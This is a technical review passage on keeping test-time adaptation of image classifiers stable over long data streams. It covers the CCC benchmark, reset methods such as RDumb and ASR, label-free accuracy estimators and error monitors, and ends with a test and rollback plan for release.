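*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark, Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC), to measure the long-run effect. Each run has 7.5 million images, equivalent to 87 days of a camera taking one picture per second. The images are made from the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs, each used about 150 times with different corruptions and cropping.

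Each image has two ImageNet-C corruptions. One weakens while the other strengthens, in severity steps of 0.25, as when fog turns to rain. Then a third corruption starts to replace the second.

To hold the difficulty constant, the researchers measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on 463 million images with different pairs of corruptions and severities. They then chose transitions that keep its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). Each difficulty has nine runs, with three orders of corruptions and three speeds of change.

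The table compares CCC with an older test in which the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C appear one after another, 750,000 images in all. The figures are ResNet-50 accuracies in percent, averaged over whole runs. ETA is EATA without its penalty on weight changes.

| Method | Older test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimation | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
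| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 21.8 | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| Conjugate pseudo-labels | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

At medium difficulty, Tent, RPL, conjugate pseudo-labels, CoTTA and ETA all did more harm than good. Only EATA and RDumb beat re-estimation, which involves no training and so accumulates no errors.

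The older test had missed the failures of RPL, CoTTA and ETA, mainly because it was too short. CoTTA's accuracy was already falling, but its average was still well above the source model's, and ETA showed no decline. The test also mixes easy and hard corruptions, so accuracy jumps with each change and a slow decline is hard to see.

### EATA: filters and a penalty

EATA changes entropy minimisation in four ways:

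1. It skips uncertain images, using the same entropy cut-off as SAR (2.76 with 1,000 classes).
2. It skips images whose predicted probabilities are too similar to the average of earlier predictions.
3. It multiplies the loss of each remaining image by exp(2.76 − H), where H is its entropy. An image with an entropy of 1 gets a weight of 5.8, and one with an entropy of 2.5 gets 1.3.
4. It adds a penalty for moving important weights away from their source values:

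β · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ(0))²

The importance Fᵢ is the average squared gradient of the loss with respect to weight i, so it is large for weights that strongly affect the predictions. With β at its default of 2,000, moving a weight by 0.1 adds a penalty of 0.02 if the weight's importance is 0.001, but only 0.0002 if it is 0.00001.

The penalty kept EATA from collapsing on CCC. At medium difficulty, accuracy was 35.4% with it and 1.1% without it. The penalty also slows adaptation, which is why ETA did two points better on the older test.

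This trade-off makes β hard to tune on short streams. Press and colleagues tried several values on the hold-out corruptions, and β = 100 gave the highest accuracy, 47.1%, compared with 44.0% for the default. On the hard level of CCC, however, the same value reached only 3.8%, compared with 8.7% for the default.

With a ViT-B/16 at medium difficulty, EATA scored 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb reached 50.2%. Raising EATA's penalty strength β to 4,000 lowered its accuracy to 16.5%. Holding the weights too tightly can't explain this drop, because a completely frozen model would score 42.0%. The strong penalty more likely makes the updates overshoot.

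### CoTTA and ROID: averaging weights

CoTTA uses a student and a teacher that both start as copies of the source model. For each batch:

1. The teacher predicts soft labels. If the source model is unsure about an image, the teacher averages its predictions over 32 altered copies.
2. The student trains towards these labels.
3. The teacher's weights become 0.999 times their old values plus 0.001 times the student's.
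4. Each student weight has a 0.1% chance of returning to its source value.

Averaging smooths out the errors of single updates but does not anchor the teacher to the source model. With a decay rate of 0.999, the source weights make up 0.999ⁿ of the average after n updates, which is 37% after 1,000 updates and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest of the average comes from the weights of past students.

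Random restoration resets each student weight about once every 1,000 updates, but never all of them together, so restored weights are mixed with weights that have drifted. When Sójka and colleagues switched restoration off, CoTTA's average accuracy over four long streams rose from 51.2% to 52.4%.

ROID has a more direct anchor. After each update it mixes the new weights with the source weights:

θ ← a · θ + (1 − a) · θ(0)

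Suppose a is 0.99 and every update pushes a weight by the same amount in the same direction. Without mixing, 1,000 updates move the weight by 1,000 times that amount, but mixing limits the total movement to 99 times that amount, however many updates there are.

*When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested ROID on CCC. With a ResNet-50, ROID reached 40.5% accuracy at medium difficulty and 12.5% at hard, slightly ahead of RDumb's 39.4% and 9.8%. With a vision transformer at hard difficulty, ROID averaged 14.3%, about the same as the source model's 14.8%, and results varied widely between runs. Adding resets raised the average to 25.7%, so ROID's mixing in of source weights does not always make resets unnecessary.

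### RDumb: starting again every 1,000 updates

RDumb runs ETA and resets the model to its source weights every 1,000 updates, which is 64,000 images at a batch size of 64. An error can therefore affect later predictions only until the next reset.

Resetting ETA works because it adapts quickly. On the hold-out corruptions, Press and colleagues found that ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images, or 200 updates, and then declined more slowly than it had risen. The model therefore spends most of the interval between resets near its best accuracy.

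At medium difficulty, RDumb beat EATA on seven of nine networks by an average of 4.5 points and lost on the other two by 0.25. But RDumb can still make a model less accurate than leaving it unadapted. At the hard level, a Swin transformer scored 9.3% unadapted and 8.0% with RDumb.

### Teacher-student methods on long streams

Sójka and colleagues tested whether averaged teachers prevent errors from building up. They ran 20 repetitions each of CIFAR10-C, ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R and DomainNet-126, plus a medium CCC run. The shifts included drawings and other changes of style as well as corruptions. They tested AdaContrast, CoTTA, RoTTA (which trains on a class-balanced memory of recent images) and PETAL (a variant of CoTTA with an extra penalty).

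With batch sizes of 10 and 64, there were 40 combinations of method, stream and batch size. In 21 of them, accuracy ended up at least one point below the source model's.

The paper attributes the failures to a loop in which the student learns from the teacher's wrong labels, and updating the teacher with the student's weights then makes its next labels worse. It proposes keeping the teacher at the source weights throughout and using the student's predictions. The student can still learn from this fixed teacher because the two receive differently altered copies of each image. With a fixed teacher, only three of the 40 combinations finished at least one point below the source model, and all three used batches of ten.

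The figures below are accuracies in percent with batches of 64:

| Method | CIFAR10-C | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | DomainNet-126 | CCC | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 18.0 | 36.2 | 54.7 | 16.8 | 36.4 |
| Re-estimation | 79.1 | 31.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 27.3 | 46.4 |
| AdaContrast | 81.8 | 18.8 | 26.5 | 61.7 | 2.4 | 38.2 |
| AdaContrast, fixed teacher | 85.4 | 40.4 | 38.1 | 64.4 | 23.6 | 50.4 |
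| CoTTA | 56.0 | 52.8 | 50.5 | 45.6 | 8.3 | 42.7 |
| CoTTA, fixed teacher | 68.3 | 35.4 | 39.5 | 56.0 | 26.3 | 45.1 |
| RoTTA | 82.3 | 13.2 | 43.4 | 50.3 | 1.1 | 38.1 |
| RoTTA, fixed teacher | 79.7 | 32.9 | 39.7 | 56.6 | 21.7 | 46.1 |
| RDumb | 81.1 | 41.7 | 47.5 | 59.0 | 37.0 | 53.3 |

The fixed teacher raised every method's average, but only AdaContrast then beat re-estimation. On CCC, every fixed-teacher version did worse than re-estimation. AdaContrast's contrastive loss did better without the method's other parts, reaching 31.8% on CCC with a fixed teacher.

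A fixed teacher also limits how far the student can adapt, and CoTTA did 17.4 points worse with one on ImageNet-C. Letting the teacher learn during the first repetition and then fixing it recovered 9.6 of those points. However, CoTTA's advantage with a moving teacher may not last. In one test, a teacher that moved ten times more slowly than usual beat the fixed one over 20 repetitions but had fallen below it by the end of 100.

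Sójka and colleagues object to RDumb because each reset causes a sudden drop in accuracy and because the best interval between resets probably differs between deployments. On the hard level of CCC, Lim and colleagues found that about 40% of RDumb's resets lowered accuracy, by an average of 11.6 points over the next ten batches, while the helpful resets raised it by 4.3 points. After a drop, the model needed an average of 214 batches to recover, about a fifth of the interval between resets.

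Even so, resets prevented much larger losses. On the same streams, ETA averaged 9.8% with resets and 0.3% without them. In the table above, RDumb has the best average and beats the best fixed-teacher version by 10.7 points on CCC. The fixed-teacher version of AdaContrast does better than RDumb on CIFAR10-C and DomainNet-126, so it remains a good candidate when the shift is a change of style.

An operator who can't accept the drops could start adapting a fresh copy of the model in the background 200 updates before each reset. The copy would take over at the reset with most of its adaptation done. This would increase computation by about a fifth.

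### Resetting only when needed

A fixed schedule can interrupt a model that is working well or leave a failing one running. Lim and colleagues therefore propose Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), which can be added to methods such as ETA or ROID:

1. For each batch, average the class scores over all images, convert them into probabilities and measure how concentrated these are on a few classes.
2. Compare the result with its running average. If it is higher, reset.
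3. Reset only the layers nearest the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. ASR resets at least half of the layers, and more if the concentration is far above its average.
4. Between resets, pull important weights towards an average of their values from before earlier resets, so that useful changes are not lost.

At medium difficulty, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy slightly, from 40.5% to 40.1%, while ASR raised it to 42.8%. At the hard level, fixed resets raised accuracy from 12.5% to 15.4%, and ASR raised it to 22.2%. Most of this gain comes from the timing of ASR's resets and the choice of layers to reset. With only these two parts, ASR beat fixed resets by an average of 2.8 points over the three levels on a subset of the runs.

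The researchers tuned ASR on labelled images from one hard CCC run, which may favour it on this benchmark. ASR also increased ROID's running time by 60%.

Resetting on a fixed schedule is harder to justify when changes are irregular. When each corruption lasted for a random number of batches, fixed resets lowered ROID's accuracy at the hard level from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. ETA, which has no anchor, still needed resets. Its accuracy was 1.8% without them, 11.9% with fixed resets and 17.6% with ASR.

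Resets can't help a method that fails almost immediately. With ViT-Tiny, a very small model, ROID scored 0.1% at the hard level whether it used no resets, fixed resets or ASR.

*RDumb++* (Mishra, 2026) uses a simpler trigger. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of the prediction entropy, and resets the model when the entropy is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the mean. It reached 44.2% on medium CCC streams of one million images, compared with 41.6% for RDumb. Almost all of the gain came from streams that changed quickly or at medium speed. The lead was half a point on the slowest streams.

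Moving all weights only part of the way back to the source model was no better than RDumb on average. This is weaker evidence than the evidence for ASR because the streams were much shorter and the threshold was tuned on the same benchmark.

### Conditions that come back

An outdoor camera alternates between day and night, so what its model learns one night could help the next. Hoang and colleagues tested this by showing models the same corruptions 20 times, with images of the same class tending to arrive together. Two methods failed in ways that a single pass would have missed. On CIFAR-10-C, RoTTA's error rose from 24.6% on the first pass to 70.3% on the last, compared with 43.5% for the source model. On ImageNet-C, EATA's error rose from 60.4% to 99.0%.

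Their method, PeTTA, measures how far the average embedding of each predicted class has moved from its position in the source model. As this distance grows, PeTTA pulls the weights more strongly towards the source model and updates the teacher more slowly. It also trains the model to stay close to the source model's predictions. On ImageNet-C, its error fell from 65.3% to 60.2% over the 20 passes.

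PeTTA is stable, but it can adapt too little. On CCC with batches of 64, Sójka and colleagues measured its accuracy at 13.4%, below the source model's 16.8%. Hoang and colleagues report that PeTTA beats RDumb on CCC, but their version of RDumb is built on RoTTA and resets after 1,000 images instead of 1,000 batches, which leaves it little time to adapt.

Fixed resets also discard learning that the model could reuse. When Lim and colleagues repeated four severe corruptions 20 times, ROID's accuracy rose from 35.3% on the first pass to 38.0% on the last. With resets every 1,000 updates, it rose only from 35.6% to 35.8%, while with ASR it rose from 35.7% to 43.0%.

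Saving separate weights for day and night is a simple alternative if the operator knows which condition applies. The weights should be saved well before the model starts to deteriorate. When the researchers delayed ASR's resets slightly, so that it stored weights from an already deteriorating model, ETA's average accuracy fell from 36.9% to 28.3%.

### Choosing a reset interval

The interval has to give the model time to adapt but end before errors take over. Press and colleagues compared six intervals for ETA with a ResNet-50, using the hold-out corruptions:

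| Updates between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Any reset interval from 500 to 2,000 updates came within 0.7 points of the best. The best interval was about five times the 200 updates that ETA needed to reach its peak accuracy. As a starting point for other setups, the operator can run the chosen method on labelled images with the expected kind of damage, find the update at which accuracy peaks, and multiply by five. The test should then continue for at least that many updates under the hardest expected conditions, because models fail sooner when conditions are harder. On CCC, ETA's average accuracy stayed above the source model's at the easy level, but ETA collapsed at the medium level.

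The reset interval is too long if, before the planned reset, accuracy falls below what re-estimating the batch-normalisation statistics gives. For a network without batch normalisation, the comparison is with the source model. When in doubt, the shorter interval is safer, because waiting too long can lose nearly all the accuracy. By comparison, if adaptation adds ten points and accuracy rises steadily over the first 200 updates, resetting every 1,000 updates lowers average accuracy by one point, and resetting every 500 lowers it by two.

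A reset interval of 1,000 updates may not suit another method or learning rate. When Lim and colleagues replaced ASR's trigger with fixed intervals but kept its other parts, an interval of 20,000 updates worked best, and 1,000 gave an average accuracy of only 7.7%.

A higher learning rate usually calls for a shorter interval between resets. Press and colleagues found that Tent did not collapse over 100 million CIFAR10-C images, but in tests by Sójka and colleagues its accuracy fell to 20.1% on a stream of three million. The second group used batches of 64 with a learning rate of 0.001, which is common for batches of 200, and this may explain the difference.

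The time a given number of updates takes depends on the batch size. At one image per second, 1,000 updates take almost 18 hours with batches of 64 but less than three hours with batches of ten. If the operator lowers the learning rate in proportion to the batch size, keeping the number of images between resets constant is a better first guess than keeping the number of updates constant.

When conditions recur, resetting after each full cycle is worth testing. Hoang and colleagues found that RoTTA's average error on CIFAR-10-C was 24.8% with resets after each full cycle, 26.0% with resets at each change of corruption and 31.9% with resets every 1,000 images. On CIFAR-100-C, full-cycle resets again gave the lowest error, at 35.4%, compared with 36.6% for resets every 1,000 images and 43.6% for resets at each change. A known event such as a scanner replacement is still a good reason for an extra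 reset, since the old adaptation may no longer apply.

Each reset should restore everything that carries information forward: the adapted weights, the optimiser's running averages, any teacher model and any memory of past images. Otherwise old errors can return through any part that was not reset.

A monitor can trigger an earlier reset, but the fixed interval should remain the longest time between resets. Lim and colleagues also tried SAR's emergency rule, which resets only when predictions become extremely confident. At the hard level of CCC, ROID scored 5.3% with that rule, 11.8% with no resets and 14.1% with a reset every 1,000 updates.

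## Telling whether adaptation is helping

Resets limit how long a failing model stays in use, but they don't show whether the adapted model is more accurate than the source model. Without labels, an operator can only estimate this. Several methods do so from the model's own predictions, but each can miss some kind of failure. Accuracy also doesn't capture how adaptation affects confidence scores, performance on clean images or speed.

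### Falling entropy and rising confidence

Entropy minimisation lowers entropy both when it works and when it fails, so falling entropy shows only that the updates are running. In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) recorded confidence and accuracy for each batch while Tent adapted to changing corruptions of CIFAR100-C. As accuracy fell, confidence rose and the predictions narrowed to a few classes.

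Average confidence is a reliable estimate of accuracy only when a model is well calibrated. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* reports that on ImageNet-C this estimate was off by an average of 17.3 points for unadapted models, 12.7 with Tent and 34.4 with ETA. Tent and ETA had the same classification error, 56.6%. If overconfidence caused both gaps, as is likely, confidence alone would have made ETA look about 20 points more accurate than Tent.

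On the Camelyon17 tissue slides, choosing Tent's learning rate by lowest entropy gave a model that was 48.4 percentage points less accurate than the best candidate and close to guessing between the two classes.

### Weighted label flips

Press and colleagues estimate accuracy from changed predictions because, when the source model suits the images, their embeddings already form clear clusters and entropy minimisation moves few of them from one class to another. The method has three steps:

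1. Record the source model's prediction and confidence for 1,000 images.
2. Adapt the model with RDumb for 1,000 updates.
3. Classify the same images again and add up the changed predictions, giving more weight to those that were confident at the start.

The score is

WF = Σᵢ flip(i) · c(i)

where flip(i) is 1 if the prediction for image i changed and 0 otherwise, and c(i) is the image's initial confidence rank, from 0 for the least confident image to 1 for the most confident. A curve fitted on labelled clean and corrupted ImageNet images converts the score into an accuracy in percent:

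accuracy = 0.00036 · WF² − 0.32 · WF + 75.66

If 200 predictions change and their average rank is 0.5, the score is 100 and the estimate is 3.6 − 32 + 75.66, or about 47%.

With a ResNet-50, the method's mean error over 23 datasets was 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the next-best method and 26.02 for average confidence. Its largest error was 21.61 points on ImageNet-A. It also did badly on CIFAR-10, where at most about five predictions changed per dataset. Even with a new curve, its estimate for CIFAR-10's validation images was off by 16.64 points. A new network also needs its own curve. For ViT-B/16, refitting the curve lowered the mean error on ten test sets from 6.61 to 4.15 points.

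The main limitation is that the curve estimates the source model's accuracy on the new images, not whether adaptation improved it. Correcting 200 predictions gives the same score as spoiling 200 if their ranks are the same. A collapse within the 1,000 updates would change many predictions and produce a low estimate, even if the source model was accurate. A later collapse would be missed because the count stops when RDumb resets the model. The curve also never falls below 4.6%, so it can't distinguish very hard images from complete failure.

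The check takes little compute, about 20 extra forward passes per 1,000 updates. It also worked with only 100 stored images, with a mean error of 5.67 points.

### Agreement between models

The agreement method, mentioned earlier as a way to choose settings, can also estimate accuracy. The operator fits the straight line to the agreement rates of pairs of adapted models, then uses it to convert a model's accuracy on source images into an estimate of its accuracy on new images.

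Before fitting the line, the method replaces each percentage with the point on a standard normal curve that has that percentage of the area to its left. Suppose one pair of models agrees on 90% of source images and 70% of new ones, and another pair on 80% and 58%. The rescaled values are 1.28 and 0.52 for the first pair and 0.84 and 0.20 for the second, which gives a line with slope 0.73 and intercept −0.41. A model with 95% accuracy on source images (1.64 after rescaling) then has an estimated accuracy of about 79% on the new ones.

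The table gives the mean error of these estimates in percentage points:

| Test set | Unadapted models | Tent | ETA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C | 5.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Camelyon17 | 13.5 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Wildlife cameras | 2.8 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Adaptation made the estimates much better on CIFAR10-C and Camelyon17, probably because it simplified the shift. On CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise, adaptation raised the cosine similarity between each class's average embedding and its clean counterpart from 0.69 to 0.99. The remaining difference was mostly in scale, and for a linear classifier on idealised data, all accuracies fall exactly on a line when only the scale changes.

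The relationship was weaker for networks without batch normalisation and for T3A, which adapts only the last layer. The method worked with only 5% of the source images.

This method could miss a collapse in two ways. First, a model might adapt to source images without collapsing but collapse on the new ones. A line fitted to the other models would then overestimate its accuracy, although its low agreement with them on the new images would be a warning. Second, if all the models collapsed to the same class, they would agree on almost every new image, and the estimate would be far too high.

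### Disagreement under dropout

AETTA estimates a model's error rate using only that model and no source data. It classifies each image normally and then several more times with dropout, which switches off some of the network's internal signals at random. The basic estimate is the share of dropout predictions that differ from the normal one. This works if the dropout versions behave like independently trained models and their votes are calibrated, so that a class with 70% of the votes is correct 70% of the time.

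An overconfident model breaks the calibration assumption, so Lee and colleagues add a correction for predictions concentrated on a few classes:

estimated error = D · (H(p̄) / ln K)^(−3)

D is the disagreement rate, p̄ is the average prediction over the batch and its dropout passes, and K is the number of classes. If the average prediction is spread evenly over all classes, the correction factor is 1. If its entropy is 70% of the maximum, the factor is 2.9, so a disagreement rate of 20% becomes an estimated error of 58%.

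Averaged over six adaptation methods, AETTA's accuracy estimates were off by 5.1 points on CIFAR10-C, 8.6 on CIFAR100-C and 9.6 on ImageNet-C. Using average confidence as the estimate gave errors of 6.4, 25.4 and 21.7 points on the same datasets. AETTA was less reliable with some methods, and its error reached 20.2 points for EATA on CIFAR100-C.

The correction usually makes a collapse detectable. If the average prediction gives 99% probability to one of ten classes, the correction factor is about 26,000, so even a disagreement rate D of 0.1% makes the estimated error exceed 100%. But if every dropout pass agrees on every image, D and the estimated error are both zero however wrong the model is, so an operator should treat perfect agreement as a warning.

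AETTA also assumes that the classes in a batch are roughly balanced. Suppose a batch contains only dogs, and the model correctly gives "dog" an average probability of 90%, with the rest spread over nine other classes. The factor is then about 75, so 2% disagreement gives an estimated error of about 150%. Small batches cause a milder version of this problem. With 1,000 classes and a batch of 64 images, the factor would still be 4.6 even if the model confidently and correctly predicted a different class for each image.

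Lee and colleagues also reset the model when the estimate fell over consecutive batches or dropped suddenly. This improved accuracy by 11.7 points, 3.0 more than the best alternative, which was given the times when the corruption changed.

### A betting test for changes in entropy

An operator can run a statistical test that raises an alarm instead of estimating accuracy. *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (Bar, Shaer and Romano, 2024) compares the entropy of each new prediction with the source model's entropies on held-out source images. Let u be the share of these images with the same or lower entropy. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5.

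The test keeps a running score, which works like the money of a gambler betting that something has changed. For each image it multiplies the score by

b = 1 + ε · (u − 0.5)

The test sets ε from earlier images, making it positive when their entropies have been unusually high and negative when they have been unusually low. With ε = 1 and u = 0.9, an image multiplies the score by 1.4, and ten such images multiply it by 29. If nothing has changed, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value.

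The same quantities guide the adaptation. The method lowers u = 0.9 to a target rank of ½εu² + u(1 − ε/2) = 0.855 and trains the model towards the source entropy at that rank. It aims to restore the usual spread of entropies, so predicting one class with complete certainty is no longer an ideal solution.

If the model collapses to near-zero entropy, the values of u are close to 0. With ε = −1, each such image multiplies the score by almost 1.5, so the test raises an alarm quickly. The test would miss a model that predicts the wrong classes if its entropies had the same distribution as the source model's on source images. It can also raise a false alarm. For example, Tent may push entropy below its source level while accuracy is still rising.

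### Monitoring the error rate

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, test directly for a rise in error. Their monitor raises an alarm when the average error since the start of the stream exceeds the source model's error on source images by more than a tolerance, such as five points. It allows for statistical uncertainty in both errors, and in their experiments the chance of ever raising a false alarm was at most 20%.

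Because the stream has no labels, the monitor uses a lower bound on the error. It flags every prediction with a confidence below a threshold, and the bound is roughly

error ≥ (share of new images flagged) − (share of source images flagged but correct)

If the monitor flags 40% of the new images, and 8% of source images were flagged but classified correctly, the error rate on the new images is at least 32%. After each update, the monitor uses the adapted model's predictions on 1,000 labelled source images to choose a new threshold that best separates correct predictions from incorrect ones. A fixed threshold would stop working as Tent made all predictions more confident.

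The bound is valid if unnecessary flags are no more common on the new images than on the source images, with some allowance for confident errors. In the tests, this condition held almost everywhere after a short warm-up, but an operator can't check it without labels. The monitor raised no alarm on clean images or on satellite images whose error rose but stayed within the tolerance. Under severe noise, it raised an alarm within 25 batches for every adaptation method tested.

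The monitor also detected a collapse that Schirmer and colleagues caused by running Tent with a learning rate of 0.1. It probably worked because a collapsed model also misclassifies nearly all the labelled source images, so the best threshold flags almost everything. A model that failed only on the new images, with high confidence, could go undetected, because the guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures. The alarm failed for methods that adapt only the last layer, until the researchers replaced confidence with the distance between an image's embedding and the nearest class.

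A late collapse takes longer to detect because the monitor averages over the whole stream. Suppose the source error is 20%, the limit is 25%, and the model runs at 22% before it collapses to almost 100%. If the collapse comes after 1,000 good batches, the average crosses the limit about 40 batches later. If it comes after 10,000, the delay is about 400 batches, and the statistical margin lengthens both delays. Restarting the monitor at each reset shortens the delay, but each restart brings another chance of a false alarm.

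An alarm can also go off while adaptation is reducing the damage from severe noise, because the monitor compares the adapted model on new images with the source model on source images. To find out whether adaptation helps, an operator has to compare both models on the same new images.

### Calibration and forgetting

Adaptation makes confidence scores less trustworthy in ordinary classifiers, as it does in CLIP. Rusak and colleagues found that adapting a ResNet-50 raised its calibration error across ImageNet-C from 2.3 to 10.6 points. The error rose from 2.3 to 6.6 at the mildest severity and from 2.9 to 18.7 at the worst. The paper gives identical figures for RPL and entropy minimisation at every severity, probably because of a copying error, so we can't tell from them which loss harms calibration more.

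Suppose a clinic accepts predictions with 90% confidence and sends the rest to a doctor. If adaptation lowers the accuracy of those predictions to 72%, the clinic accepts almost three times as many errors as it planned for. Dividing the final class scores by a temperature chosen on labelled target images can correct this overconfidence without changing any predicted class. However, the right temperature may change as the model adapts.

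The loss of accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, mentioned earlier for RPL, depended on the severity of the corruption and on the loss function. The table gives the accuracy in percent after adaptation to each severity, compared with 74.2% for the unadapted model:

| Loss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RPL | 74.7 | 73.9 | 73.0 | 71.8 | 69.8 |
| Entropy minimisation | 74.3 | 73.2 | 72.3 | 70.7 | 68.0 |

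Rusak and colleagues recomputed the batch statistics on the clean images before each test, so the losses in accuracy come from the changed scales and shifts. A camera model that has adapted to fog will therefore make worse predictions when the fog clears, until it readapts or is reset. These losses matter less after a permanent change, such as a new scanner.

### Computing cost

Most benchmarks present the next batch only after a method has finished with the current one. *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* (2023) introduced a protocol in which images arrive at a constant rate, the fastest the source model can handle. If a method takes three times as long as the source model, it adapts to only one batch in three, and the latest available version of the model classifies the other two.

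The figures below are errors in percent for a ResNet-50 at the highest severity of ImageNet-C:

| Method | Stream waits | Constant speed |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Re-estimation, blended with source statistics | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| MEMO | 76.3 | 81.9 |

SAR did better than Tent and SHOT when the data stream paused until each update finished, but worse than both when data arrived at a constant speed, because SAR computes two gradients per update. At constant speed, CoTTA became worse than re-estimation, and MEMO lost almost all of its gain. SHOT improved slightly, perhaps because it had been updating the model too much at its recommended settings.

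This ranking applies when images arrive as fast as the source model can classify them. A camera that takes one picture per second may leave enough time to run every method in the table.

Methods from 2025 differ in speed too. In the SAR² tests described earlier, Tent processed about 455 images per second and SAR² about 221. On a device one-twentieth as fast, the rates would be about 23 and 11, so only Tent could keep up with a camera that sends 15 images per second. Memory can also be a limit, because the device must store the network's internal signals to compute gradients. An operator should therefore measure speed and peak memory on the device that will run the model.

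### A test plan before release

1. **Choose the baselines.** Run the source model, re-estimation (if the network has batch normalisation) and the adapted model on the same labelled target images. Rusak and colleagues also recommend testing adaptation on the most robust model available, since a gain on a weak model may be of little practical use.

2. **Keep some images out of the adaptation.** Set aside about 20% of the target images, as Nielen and colleagues did when they compared class shares, and score the model on them at regular intervals and after the last update. An average over the stream can hide a late collapse. If accuracy is 70% for the first 900 batches and 0.1% for the last 100, the average is still 63%. Against a source model at 50%, this looks like a gain of 13 points, although the final model is useless.

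3. **Test several stream orders.** Use the recorded order, a shuffled order, long runs of one class and a mixture of conditions. Make each stream at least as long as the planned time between resets and repeat it with different random seeds. Judge the method by its worst result as well as its average.

4. **Measure the side effects.** Record accuracy for each class and site, calibration error, accuracy on clean source images, and speed and memory at the rate at which images will arrive. Try the chosen alarm in these runs too, including one with a learning rate high enough to cause a collapse, and note how long it takes to respond.

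### Checks after release

The most useful check is to run a frozen copy of the source model on the same images as the adapted model. This requires one extra forward pass per image, and the frozen copy can replace the adapted model if adaptation fails. For a network with batch normalisation, the frozen copy can use re-estimated statistics if they gave the stronger baseline.

The frozen copy also makes fresh labels go further. Where the two models agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so only the images on which they disagree affect the comparison:

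gain = d · (a − s)

Here d is the share of images on which the models disagree. In a random sample of those images, a is the share the adapted model gets right and s is the share the source model gets right.

Suppose the models disagree on 15% of images, and an expert labels 100 of these. The adapted model is right on 55, the source model on 25 and neither on 20. The estimated gain in accuracy is 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.3 points. Labelling 100 images chosen at random from the whole stream would give a standard error of about 3.4 points. Some random labels are still needed to estimate how accurate each model is, because the disagreements only show which one is better and by how much.

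Between rounds of labelling, the operator can compare how large a share of each model's predictions goes to its most common class. In the four cases of Nielen and colleagues described earlier, a limit of ten percentage points on the rise in this share would have separated the two collapses from the two stable runs. Four cases are too few to set a general limit, so the operator should choose one from the trial runs. Each comparison has to cover enough images for the class mix to even out, because a genuine run of one class also raises the share.

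The operator should write the rollback rule before release. One possible rule is to switch to the frozen copy immediately if the class share crosses its limit or the error monitor raises an alarm. The rule would also trigger a switch if the labelled gain is below one standard error in two consecutive checks. The frozen copy then stays in use until new labels show what went wrong. Some of these rollbacks will be unnecessary, but they lose only the gain from adaptation for a while, whereas a collapsed model can get almost every image wrong.
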